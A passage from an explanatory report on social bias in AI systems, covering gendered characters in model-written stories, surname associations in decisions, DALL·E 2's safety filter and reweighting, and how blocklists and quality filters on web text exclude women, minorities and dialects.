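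| All models, river stories only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river stories only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The river row is the fair comparison between models and people, because the people wrote only about a river. In that setting, models produced about a fifth as many female animals as people did, but four fifths as many male ones. Across all settings, only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. All nine of Mistral's female characters were cats.

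The people were readers of one website who answered through social media or email, so they don't represent writers in general. They were also far from balanced. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that in Walsh's earlier survey of 300 popular children's books, most of the common animals were usually male, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female.

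Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, and that this has hidden the bias instead of removing it. They did not test the idea, and Walsh calls it "our hypothesis" in the university's announcement. The idea is plausible because a rule learned from sensitive questions about doctors and nurses could easily spread to stories about bears. The researchers had chosen animals partly because they expected that developers had not prepared models for them.

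Their figures suggest that neutral wording can't fully explain the low share of female characters. If a patch made characters in people's river stories neutral at random until only 34.4 per cent had a gender, as in the models' stories, about 8.7 per cent of all characters would still be female. That is three times the share in the models' stories. To account for the difference, either the patch made female characters neutral much more often than male ones, or the models started with a stronger male bias than people have.

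The differences between models also suggest that neutrality alone does not explain the loss of female characters. Olmo 3 made its animals gender-neutral most often, yet its gendered animals were female almost as often as those in people's stories. GPT-5.1 made its animals neutral least often, and its gendered animals were among the most likely to be male.

Researchers could also test the hypothesis on Olmo 3, because its developers publish versions from before and after post-training. If the base model wrote more "she" and less "it" than the tuned model, tuning would be the likely cause. If both wrote similar stories, the pattern would come from the pretraining data, where animals may already often be "it" or "he".

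### From association to decision

One reply to the dialect findings is that a hidden association matters only if it changes how a model treats someone. The most direct support comes from *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which carry strong class associations. In one task, the models divided 100 points among possible schools or universities for a person, given only the surname. In another, they scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence under different names.

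Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common ones, but its scores for applicants with the two kinds of surname differed by only 0.01 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 53.6 and 0.05. In five of the eight models, any effect on decisions was too small to matter by a threshold set in advance, and the other three did not clearly favour elite names. GPT-5.4 Mini always declined to guess a person's status when it had that option, but gave elite names 40.8 extra points when it had to answer. Here too, tuning seems to have changed what the model stated without removing the association, though the association did no visible harm.

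The near-zero effects on decisions are more informative than the paper's headline finding that associations don't predict those effects. The paper tested only eight models, and their decisions showed hardly any bias to predict. X also cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which found no reliable link between bias inside a model and bias in its applications.

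Other experiments have found effects on behaviour. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) used GPT-4o to control simulated people with assigned traits such as gender or political views. The model showed significant bias in 1 of 12 cases when asked directly, but the simulated people acted differently by group in 11 of 12. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds, because making a liberal and a conservative character behave differently is not the same as treating a real applicant unfairly.

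*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) offers a better clue to when associations matter. GPT-4's word associations predicted its later decisions better than an embedding-based measure did, and its decisions were less biased when it didn't have to compare people. The dialect gaps also mostly grew in side-by-side comparisons. In the Chilean study, models scored one applicant at a time and had relevant evidence for each, whereas the models in the invented trials had only a tweet.

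A low-risk result for single, well-documented applications therefore doesn't show that a model is safe for ranking many applications with little detail, which is closer to how an employer might use it. Surnames are also a weaker test than dialect in one respect, because a recruiter can hide a name, but an applicant's dialect may appear in everything they write.

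## DALL·E 2's safety filter and the reweighting that followed

Tuning and prompt rewriting do not change the training data. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI also changed the data by removing violent and sexual images before training. The filter removed a larger share of the images of women than of men, although it was not designed to select by gender, and this made the model more biased. In 2022, OpenAI described the problem and a correction that gives some of the remaining images more weight in training.

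### The filter and the missing women

DALL·E 2's training set held hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, far too many for people to check. OpenAI therefore trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred labelled examples for each category. It improved them in two ways:

- To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged. OpenAI set the threshold so low for this step that most of these images were harmless.
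- To find unsafe images that the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which unsafe images they tended to miss, and searched the full dataset for similar pictures.

For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch nearly all the unsafe images, even though it would also remove many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something new through later training is much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

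To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced fewer explicit and violent images. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent.

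That difference seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. Suppose 100 such pictures show 75 men and 25 women. Removing 6 per cent of the men and 14 per cent of the women would raise the share of men from 75 to only 77 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the filter would have to remove about 21 of the 25 women. Losses were probably much heavier than average in some kinds of picture, and guidance would then magnify the effect. Chance may also have played a part, since OpenAI did not publish how many images it compared.

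### Sexualised pictures or biased classifiers?

OpenAI suggested two causes, which could both apply. The dataset may show women in sexualised pictures more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also flag harmless pictures of women.

Evidence supports each explanation, though none of it comes from OpenAI's own data or classifiers. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe report in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) that searches of LAION-400M for words such as "Latina", "Desi" and "nun" repeatedly returned sexual images. LAION had said when announcing the dataset that less than 1 per cent of its images were unsafe.

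Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on photographs of people from two datasets they treated as free of unsafe images. The table shows the percentage of photographs each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Conceptual Captions: women | Conceptual Captions: men | COCO: women | COCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
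| NSFW-CNN | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LAION's CLIP-based classifier | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Most of the women in the wrongly flagged pictures were doing ordinary things, such as eating or playing sport. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the classification often centred on women's faces. In one photograph, LAION's classifier reacted to a woman's face rather than to the much more exposed man beside her.

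The gap ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 28, so a developer could reduce the problem by testing several classifiers before choosing one. The two causes are still hard to separate. Conceptual Captions comes from the web, and Leu and colleagues suspect it contains more borderline images than COCO. If more of those images show women, part of the gap comes from the images themselves.

### How the reweighting works

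OpenAI's correction does not depend on knowing the cause. It aims to give the filtered dataset the same make-up as the original without putting the unsafe images back. The procedure resembles one that Choi and colleagues published in 2019:

1. Draw equal numbers of images at random from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a weak classifier to estimate which dataset each image came from.
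3. Give every image in the filtered dataset a weight of P(unfiltered given image) ÷ P(filtered given image).
4. Multiply the image's training loss by that weight.

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the probability for the filtered dataset is 0.2, and the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The classifier trained on equal numbers of images from each dataset, so a weight of 4 means that images of that kind make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data. Counting each remaining image of that kind four times restores their original share.

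OpenAI illustrates the idea with cats and dogs. Take 100 pictures of each, and a filter that removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so a model trained on them would draw about twice as many cats. Doubling the loss for every dog would fix this. The general formula reaches the same balance:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfiltered data | 1/2 | 1/2 |
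| Share of filtered data | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| P(unfiltered given image) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Pictures left | 50 | 25 |
| Pictures left × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The probability is the unfiltered share divided by the sum of the two shares, which for dogs is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. After reweighting, each dog image counts twice as much as each cat image, and nobody has to specify cats and dogs as categories in advance.

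The classifier has to be weak because a perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes. Every picture that remains appears once in each dataset, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight. In the example, that weight would be (1/200) ÷ (1/75) = 0.375 for cats and dogs alike, and cats would still outnumber dogs two to one. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognise a broad category such as "dog" without being able to tell which dogs the filter would remove. It used a small CLIP model with a linear classifier on top.

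OpenAI then used the weights to train the filtered GLIDE model further. On the prompts where OpenAI had seen extra bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI also recounted the caption words, this time counting each caption in proportion to its image's weight. The reductions of 14 and 6 per cent became 1 and −1 per cent, so one word was now slightly rarer than in the original data and the other slightly more common. OpenAI lists the two words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which word, but the gap between the reductions shrank from eight percentage points to two either way.

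### What the weights can't restore

The reweighting is meant to match the unfiltered dataset, including its bias. Even if it worked perfectly, the model would draw more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", as the unfiltered model did. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats the original bias as a separate and harder problem.

Reweighting also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely. Suppose the filter removed every picture of breastfeeding. The classifier might raise the weights of other pictures of women, and the count for "woman" would recover, but the model would still have no pictures of breastfeeding to learn from.

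Where only a few pictures remain, large weights make the model depend heavily on them. If ten pictures of female surgeons each have a weight of 4, they count as forty but still show only ten scenes, and a wrong caption has four times the effect. Very large weights might also make the model more likely to copy training images. OpenAI notes that doubling an image's loss has the same effect as repeating the image, and it found that DALL·E 2's predecessors reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates. It removed almost a quarter of the dataset to solve that problem.

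The keyword check is the weakest part of the evidence. As in LAION, many captions for pictures of women don't mention gender. The count also combines all kinds of pictures, so it could look fine while women remained scarce in pictures of executives. OpenAI calls the check "just a proxy" and did not publish counts of the men and women in the generated images.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI justified the change by saying that it enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Loosening a filter has an advantage over reweighting because it keeps images that a stricter filter would remove, along with whatever variety they contain.

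OpenAI published no comparison of DALL·E 3 with and without the looser filters. In OpenAI's later comparison with GPT-4o, DALL·E 3 still generated mostly images of men, so loosening the filters did not eliminate the skew, though it might have been worse with stricter ones. OpenAI was also rewriting users' prompts by then, which makes the filters' effect harder to isolate.

Looser filters could also make a model less safe. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering by training the same image generator on datasets of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe images. Prompts designed to elicit unsafe images succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when none of the training images were unsafe, 22.8 per cent when 1.2 per cent were, and 28.2 per cent when 5 per cent were. Ordinary prompts produced unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time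 in every case. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

*No Safe Dose* reports that removing the unsafe 1.2 per cent of the training data cut unsafe output across all the prompts from 20.6 to 16.6 per cent. Keeping only images that four different classifiers all rated safe meant discarding another 14.7 per cent of the data, but reduced unsafe output by only three more percentage points. This supports OpenAI's move away from very broad filters, but most of the study's training images were AI-generated, and it did not measure gender or race, so it doesn't show who was in the discarded images.

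The study complicates OpenAI's original argument for filtering strictly and teaching the model more later. After further training on attractive images, all of which the four classifiers rated safe, the filtered model's unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent.

Filters can also have unexpected effects on things other than depictions of people. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter that the image generator's developers tried, with rules for properties such as brightness and aspect ratio. They dropped it after the model's score for drawing text fell from 0.52 to 0.12.

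### Whom CLIP filtering excludes

Quality filters usually remove much more than OpenAI's 5 per cent. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways to build image-text datasets, starts from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl. One of its standard filters keeps the 30 per cent of pairs whose images and captions match best, as scored by CLIP. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied this filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs and examined which groups it excluded.

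They first ran a commercial face-labelling program on 100,000 of the images and found about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Among these, images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1 per cent before filtering and by 63.9 per cent afterwards, so the female share fell from 41 to 38 per cent. OpenAI's reweighting could in principle reverse this fall with weights of only about 1.09 for women and 0.95 for men, but the female share would still be only 41 per cent. Under a second labelling method, based on CLIP's representations, the pass rate was also lower for women (25 per cent) than for men (28 per cent).

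The gender gap depended on age. Among people under 20, female faces passed more often than male ones. Above 20 the pattern reversed, and older women had particularly low pass rates.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter removes the most from groups that were already scarce. Their results for gender fit this description, but their results for race fit it only partly. Images the CLIP-based method labelled Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those labelled White, Latino and then Black. White faces made up two thirds of the total before filtering and were still the majority afterwards.

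Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Web text filters can have a similar effect, but they often search for offensive words, while this filter only scores how well a caption fits its picture. English captions passed 48 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent overall, and pages from non-Western countries tended to pass less often than pages from Western ones.

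The filter changed associations as well as totals. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they mentioned women. Some of these differences may come from the websites rather than from CLIP, because sites that cover certain groups may write better alt-text. Hong and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data.

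*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares image-text matching models trained on 5 billion pairs selected by CLIP score, 5 billion selected by another classifier, and 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. The CLIP filter gave the best results on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western content. Both filtered datasets led to worse results on cultural diversity and fairness than the unfiltered one. The models don't generate images, so this is only indirect evidence about image generators.

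### A filter that favours women

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive an image is, skews the opposite way on gender from DALL·E 2's filter. Stability AI used it to select training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied a commonly used threshold that keeps about 625,000 of 1.2 billion images. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to pass, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the remaining captions, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none.

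The predictor learned from ratings by users of an English-language photography contest site and by AI enthusiasts. In one of the three sets of ratings, 50 volunteers supplied 87 per cent of the scores. If the filter favours women in flattering portraits, it could raise their overall share while strengthening the link between women and appearance. Adding women in this way may do little to change the results of a request like "a ceo".

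*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of this predictor and three similar programs, argues that they reward image fidelity rather than particular groups. If so, making the predictor ignore gender would not help much, because the skew would come from the kinds of pictures each group appears in. Reweighting could still correct the totals, since it only requires knowing the make-up of the data before and after filtering.

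## Filters on web text and whose pages they remove

Developers of language models also filter scraped data before training, and text filters can reduce the representation of some groups, as image filters do. Researchers know more about text filters because they can compare the pages a filter kept with those it removed, at least for a few open corpora.

### Three kinds of text filter

A blocklist is the simplest kind of filter. Software searches each page for the listed words and drops the whole page if it finds one. If the list includes "sex", the software drops any page with the sentence "The clinic runs sex education classes for parents".

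A toxicity classifier scores text from 0 to 1, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. The classifier learns from online comments that people labelled toxic or harmless. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that words such as "gay" can raise the score because they are relatively common in toxic comments. Other mistakes are harder to explain. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that the classifier that helped to clean Dolma, an open corpus, flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine the blood clots inside.

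The third kind, a quality classifier, keeps pages that resemble a reference corpus. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. It uses logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative weight, adds the weights up to a total s, and converts the total to a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

Suppose "president" has a weight of 0.9, "election" 1.2, "my" −0.5, "Christmas" −0.8 and "dress" −0.4, and all other words have a weight of zero. "The president won the election" totals 2.1, which gives a probability of 0.89. "My mum made my Christmas dress" totals −2.2, counting "my" twice, which gives a probability of 0.10. The filter would probably drop the second sentence, even though nothing is wrong with it.

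### C4's blocklist

Google trained its T5 models on C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl. C4's makers removed every page containing a word from a list originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed.

The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of n words has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^n of being removed, which is 5 per cent for 500 words and 39 per cent for 5,000. Some of the removed pages may also be long erotic stories, which would raise their average length.

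Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject. Only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. They read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but it also removed many on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

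The best-known finding is that the blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages that a classifier trained on tweets had labelled African American English (AAE) and 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those labelled White-aligned English.

The labels behind these figures are not very reliable. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of AAE read C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts with the least certain labels and in only 23 per cent of those with the most certain. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42 per cent removal rate therefore partly reflects the removal of pages about rap. Still, the blocklist reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of AAE that the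 team measured, so it probably removed real dialect too.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filtering methods and found that most kept mainstream English more often than AAE. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages judged educational, had the lowest share of AAE of any corpus they examined, at 0.0009 per cent of documents. A similar educational filter reduced measured stereotypes the most among the 25 data recipes tested with DataDecide. A developer who chose a filter by its stereotype score alone could end up with a corpus containing almost no AAE.

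### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average.

Each effect is modest. An increase of one percentage point in the average score goes with any one of the following:

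- a county with 14 percentage points more urban residents
- a ZIP code with 17 percentage points more college graduates
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

The effects add up, however. The model predicts a gap of about 12.5 points between a school in a wholly urban county and one in a wholly rural county if the urban school also has four times as many students and its area has home values four times as high and 40 percentage points more graduates. All the measured factors together account for only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

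Subject matter has a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The comparison between schools did not control for subject, so rural students may score lower partly because they write less about national politics. That would explain how the filter disadvantages them, but it would still be just as likely to remove their pages.

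The scores also corresponded poorly to other kinds of quality. Factually reliable news sites scored no higher than unreliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Scores for essays from an English-language exam depended far more on the question than on the grade the essay received, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored highest by a wide margin.

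### What website authors say about themselves

School newspapers are a narrow sample. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing the person or organisation behind them. They ran ten filters on another page from each site, six to assess quality and four to detect English.

When the team removed the 10 per cent of pages that a GPT-3-style filter scored lowest, they lost 33 per cent of pages by home inspectors and 24 per cent of pages by estate agents. A filter trained only on Wikipedia removed 20 per cent of pages by people who called themselves "momma". When the team instead kept only the top-scoring 10 per cent, the Wikipedia filter kept 33 per cent of pages by sopranos. Wikipedia covers music well and is unlikely to include a parent's blog, so these filters partly select by subject.

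Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages, even within the same subject. The team had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are lists of products.

One language detector removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those linked to Northern Europe, although an earlier check had classed all of them as English. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detector misclassified as foreign text. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's GDP and its scores. This is compatible with the school results, which compare neighbourhoods within one country.

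They also point out that exclusion isn't always a harm, since some authors would rather not have their work used for training.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to current commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, do not describe any harm filtering. A 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still relies on Gururangan and Lucy for its account of whom quality filters exclude.

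### Mentions of gender and origin

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined the people mentioned in a text rather than its authors. They took about 100,000 English documents from the August 2024 Common Crawl and found sentences that mentioned a gender, a nationality or a named person whose details they could look up. They ran four filters on these sentences: C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each system flagged.

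| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

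The team calculated these figures on 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that C4's blocklist would remove three quarters of all transgender mentions from a corpus.

Comparing a blocklist's effect on two groups using only flagged sentences can create a gap where none exists. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each group, and the blocklist flags 200 of them in each case. Other filters flag a further 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. The blocklist then accounts for 50 per cent of the flagged sentences about the first group (200 of 400) and 80 per cent of those about the second (200 of 250), although it removes 2 per cent of all sentences about each group.

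The figures are also inconsistent with the paper's description. If each sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100 per cent. For cisgender mentions, they add up to 77.3 per cent. The team may have used looser thresholds to choose the sentences than to calculate the rates, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The guardrails provide less independent support than they seem to, because the team tested them on the same preselected sentences and their results tend to match the blocklist's. A group with many sexual words in its sentences will therefore score high on both.

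Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study gives a better idea of the scale because it counted all mentions of named people in the same crawl, flagged or not. The table shows the percentage of mentions removed. The study uses "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
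|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, a gap of one or two percentage points. C4's makers dropped whole pages rather than sentences, which would increase the losses. The quality filters removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. There is no comparable figure for transgender people, so the size of that gap is unknown.

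Some of the removed mentions of women came from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women mentioned in sentences flagged as harmful. Other matches look accidental. The blocklist's most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name, and one of Hatebase's matches was "married to".

### Two annotators and 500 sentences

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of the text that guardrails flagged.

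The annotators agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was a moderate 0.46, because two people who both keep most sentences will often agree by chance. The team had also oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. At least one system had passed each of those sentences, so people would probably keep more of them than of flagged text in general.

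The students' answers also depended on the question, which asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of losing it. One student would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. A developer who considers such advertisements spam would drop it for that reason. The 88.5 per cent is good evidence that filters often flag text people find acceptable, but it isn't an error rate for filtering the web.

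### Why nearly every Central American mention was flagged

The blocklist flagged 99.3 per cent of Central American mentions, compared with 64.7 per cent for Northern America and 70.9 per cent for the Caribbean. A rate this high could come from a few websites that repeat the same words. An adult site that lists videos by nationality, for example, might print "Guatemalan" and "Honduran" beside the same sexual terms on hundreds of pages. The blocklist and guardrails would flag nearly all of those pages, while the slur list and hate-speech classifier would flag almost none, which matches the table.

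The sample contains at least 400 sentences, since Hatebase flagged 0.2 per cent of them and even one flagged sentence in a smaller set would round to a higher rate. But those sentences could come from a handful of documents. The paper does not report how many documents mention Central America or which words triggered the blocklist, and it describes no step for removing repeated sentences. Its confidence intervals for these rates also treat each sentence as independent. The cause is therefore unverified, and the figure is weak evidence that filters treat Central Americans differently.

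### The case for filtering

Filters reduce harmful output. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the pages that had high toxicity scores. They had each model continue the same prompts 25 times each and counted the prompts that led to at least one continuation classed as toxic.

| Training data | Pages kept | Toxic after a harmless prompt | Toxic after a toxic prompt |
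|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| C4, mild toxicity filter | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| C4, stronger filter | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| C4, strongest filter | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| C4, with a filter on the output instead | 100% | 5% | 31% |

The same classifier chose the training pages and scored the results, which could exaggerate the benefit, but human ratings also improved. C4 had already been through its blocklist, so even the model in the first row was trained on filtered text. GPT-2's training data was closer to unfiltered, with about 4.3 per cent of documents toxic, against 0.6 per cent of C4. Without a prompt, GPT-2 produced toxic text about twice as often as the model trained on C4. The two models differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

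The output filter in the last row did better than any of the data filters. It left the training data unchanged and used a separate classifier to check up to four possible continuations and choose one with a low toxicity score. A company can run this filter on its own servers, but people who download an open model can leave it out. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues for filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data for this reason.

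Quality filters cannot replace harm filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all the sentences they tested and about 90 per cent of those that other filters flagged as harmful, so the flagged sentences were more likely to pass than the rest. *Towards Safer Pretraining* reports that C4 and FineWeb, both filtered corpora, still contain harmful material.

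Filtering also reduces some of a model's abilities. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with different filters and found a trade-off between the benefits of filtering and the models' abilities. Stranisci and Hardmeier note, for example, that models trained on text without toxic content become worse at recognising it.

### Does removing mentions change the model?

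The most direct evidence comes from Welbl and colleagues, whose methods for reducing toxicity included filtering the training data. These methods increased the model's loss (its prediction error) more on text about marginalised groups, including positive descriptions, and on text in their dialects than on other text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern in detoxified models, and crowdworkers also rated the models' writing as worse when the prompt was in African American English.

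These experiments show that reducing toxicity can make a model worse at handling a group's language. They don't show that it makes the model more prejudiced, and they didn't test C4's blocklist. Dodge and colleagues say that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a "direct consequence" of removing such text, but they didn't train a model to test this. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues likewise infer effects on models from other studies.

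*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the open multilingual model of that name, cites a finding that models trained on pages chosen by their Reddit links prioritize American views. This way of choosing pages may not be the only cause, since just over half the pages in C4 are hosted in the United States, though its makers did not use Reddit links to select them.

Removing mentions of a group could improve how a model describes it. Suppose 1,000 pages mention lesbians and 300 of them are pornographic. A blocklist removes all 300, along with 85 harmless pages, so the harmless share of the removed pages is close to what Dodge and colleagues found. Representation gets worse because the group loses 38 per cent of its mentions. But the share of pages linking lesbians with pornography falls from 30 per cent to zero, which eliminates that association bias. A model trained on the remaining 615 pages might learn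 less about lesbians but also stereotype them less.

The DataDecide experiments varied quality filters and sources rather than blocklists, so their models' stereotype scores can't show what a blocklist does. Dodge and colleagues have published C4 both with and without its blocklist, so its effect can be tested directly. A lab could train the same model on equal amounts of text from each version, using several random seeds, and compare how well the resulting models predict text about each group and how they describe its members.

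## Common Crawl with and without filters: scale against curation

C4's blocklist removed about a fifth of the corpus's text, and newer filters are far stricter. DCLM-Baseline, which several of the DataDecide recipes draw on, keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto point out in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that this is too little for a model with a trillion parameters, even if it trains on the data several times. By a common rule of thumb, such a model needs about 20 trillion tokens.

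Filtering makes the average page more useful but leaves fewer pages. Which effect matters more depends on how much compute the developer has for training. A small training run ends before the model has seen all the good pages, but a very large one uses them all, and the developer then has to repeat them or let in worse ones. Most research on this trade-off measures general ability rather than social bias.

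### Filtering when there is text to spare

Two corpora from 2024 set the pattern for strict filtering. DCLM-Baseline was built by removing pages that were repetitive, badly formed or not in English, deduplicating the rest, and keeping the pages that a small classifier ranked highest. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model scored pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to predict those scores with little enough compute to cover billions of pages.

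*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs no such classifier. Software sorts documents into a tree of clusters with similar content, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rates up to 100 pieces of text from a cluster. The software keeps the whole cluster if the average rating is clearly high and discards it if the average is clearly low. Otherwise, it moves on to the smaller clusters inside.

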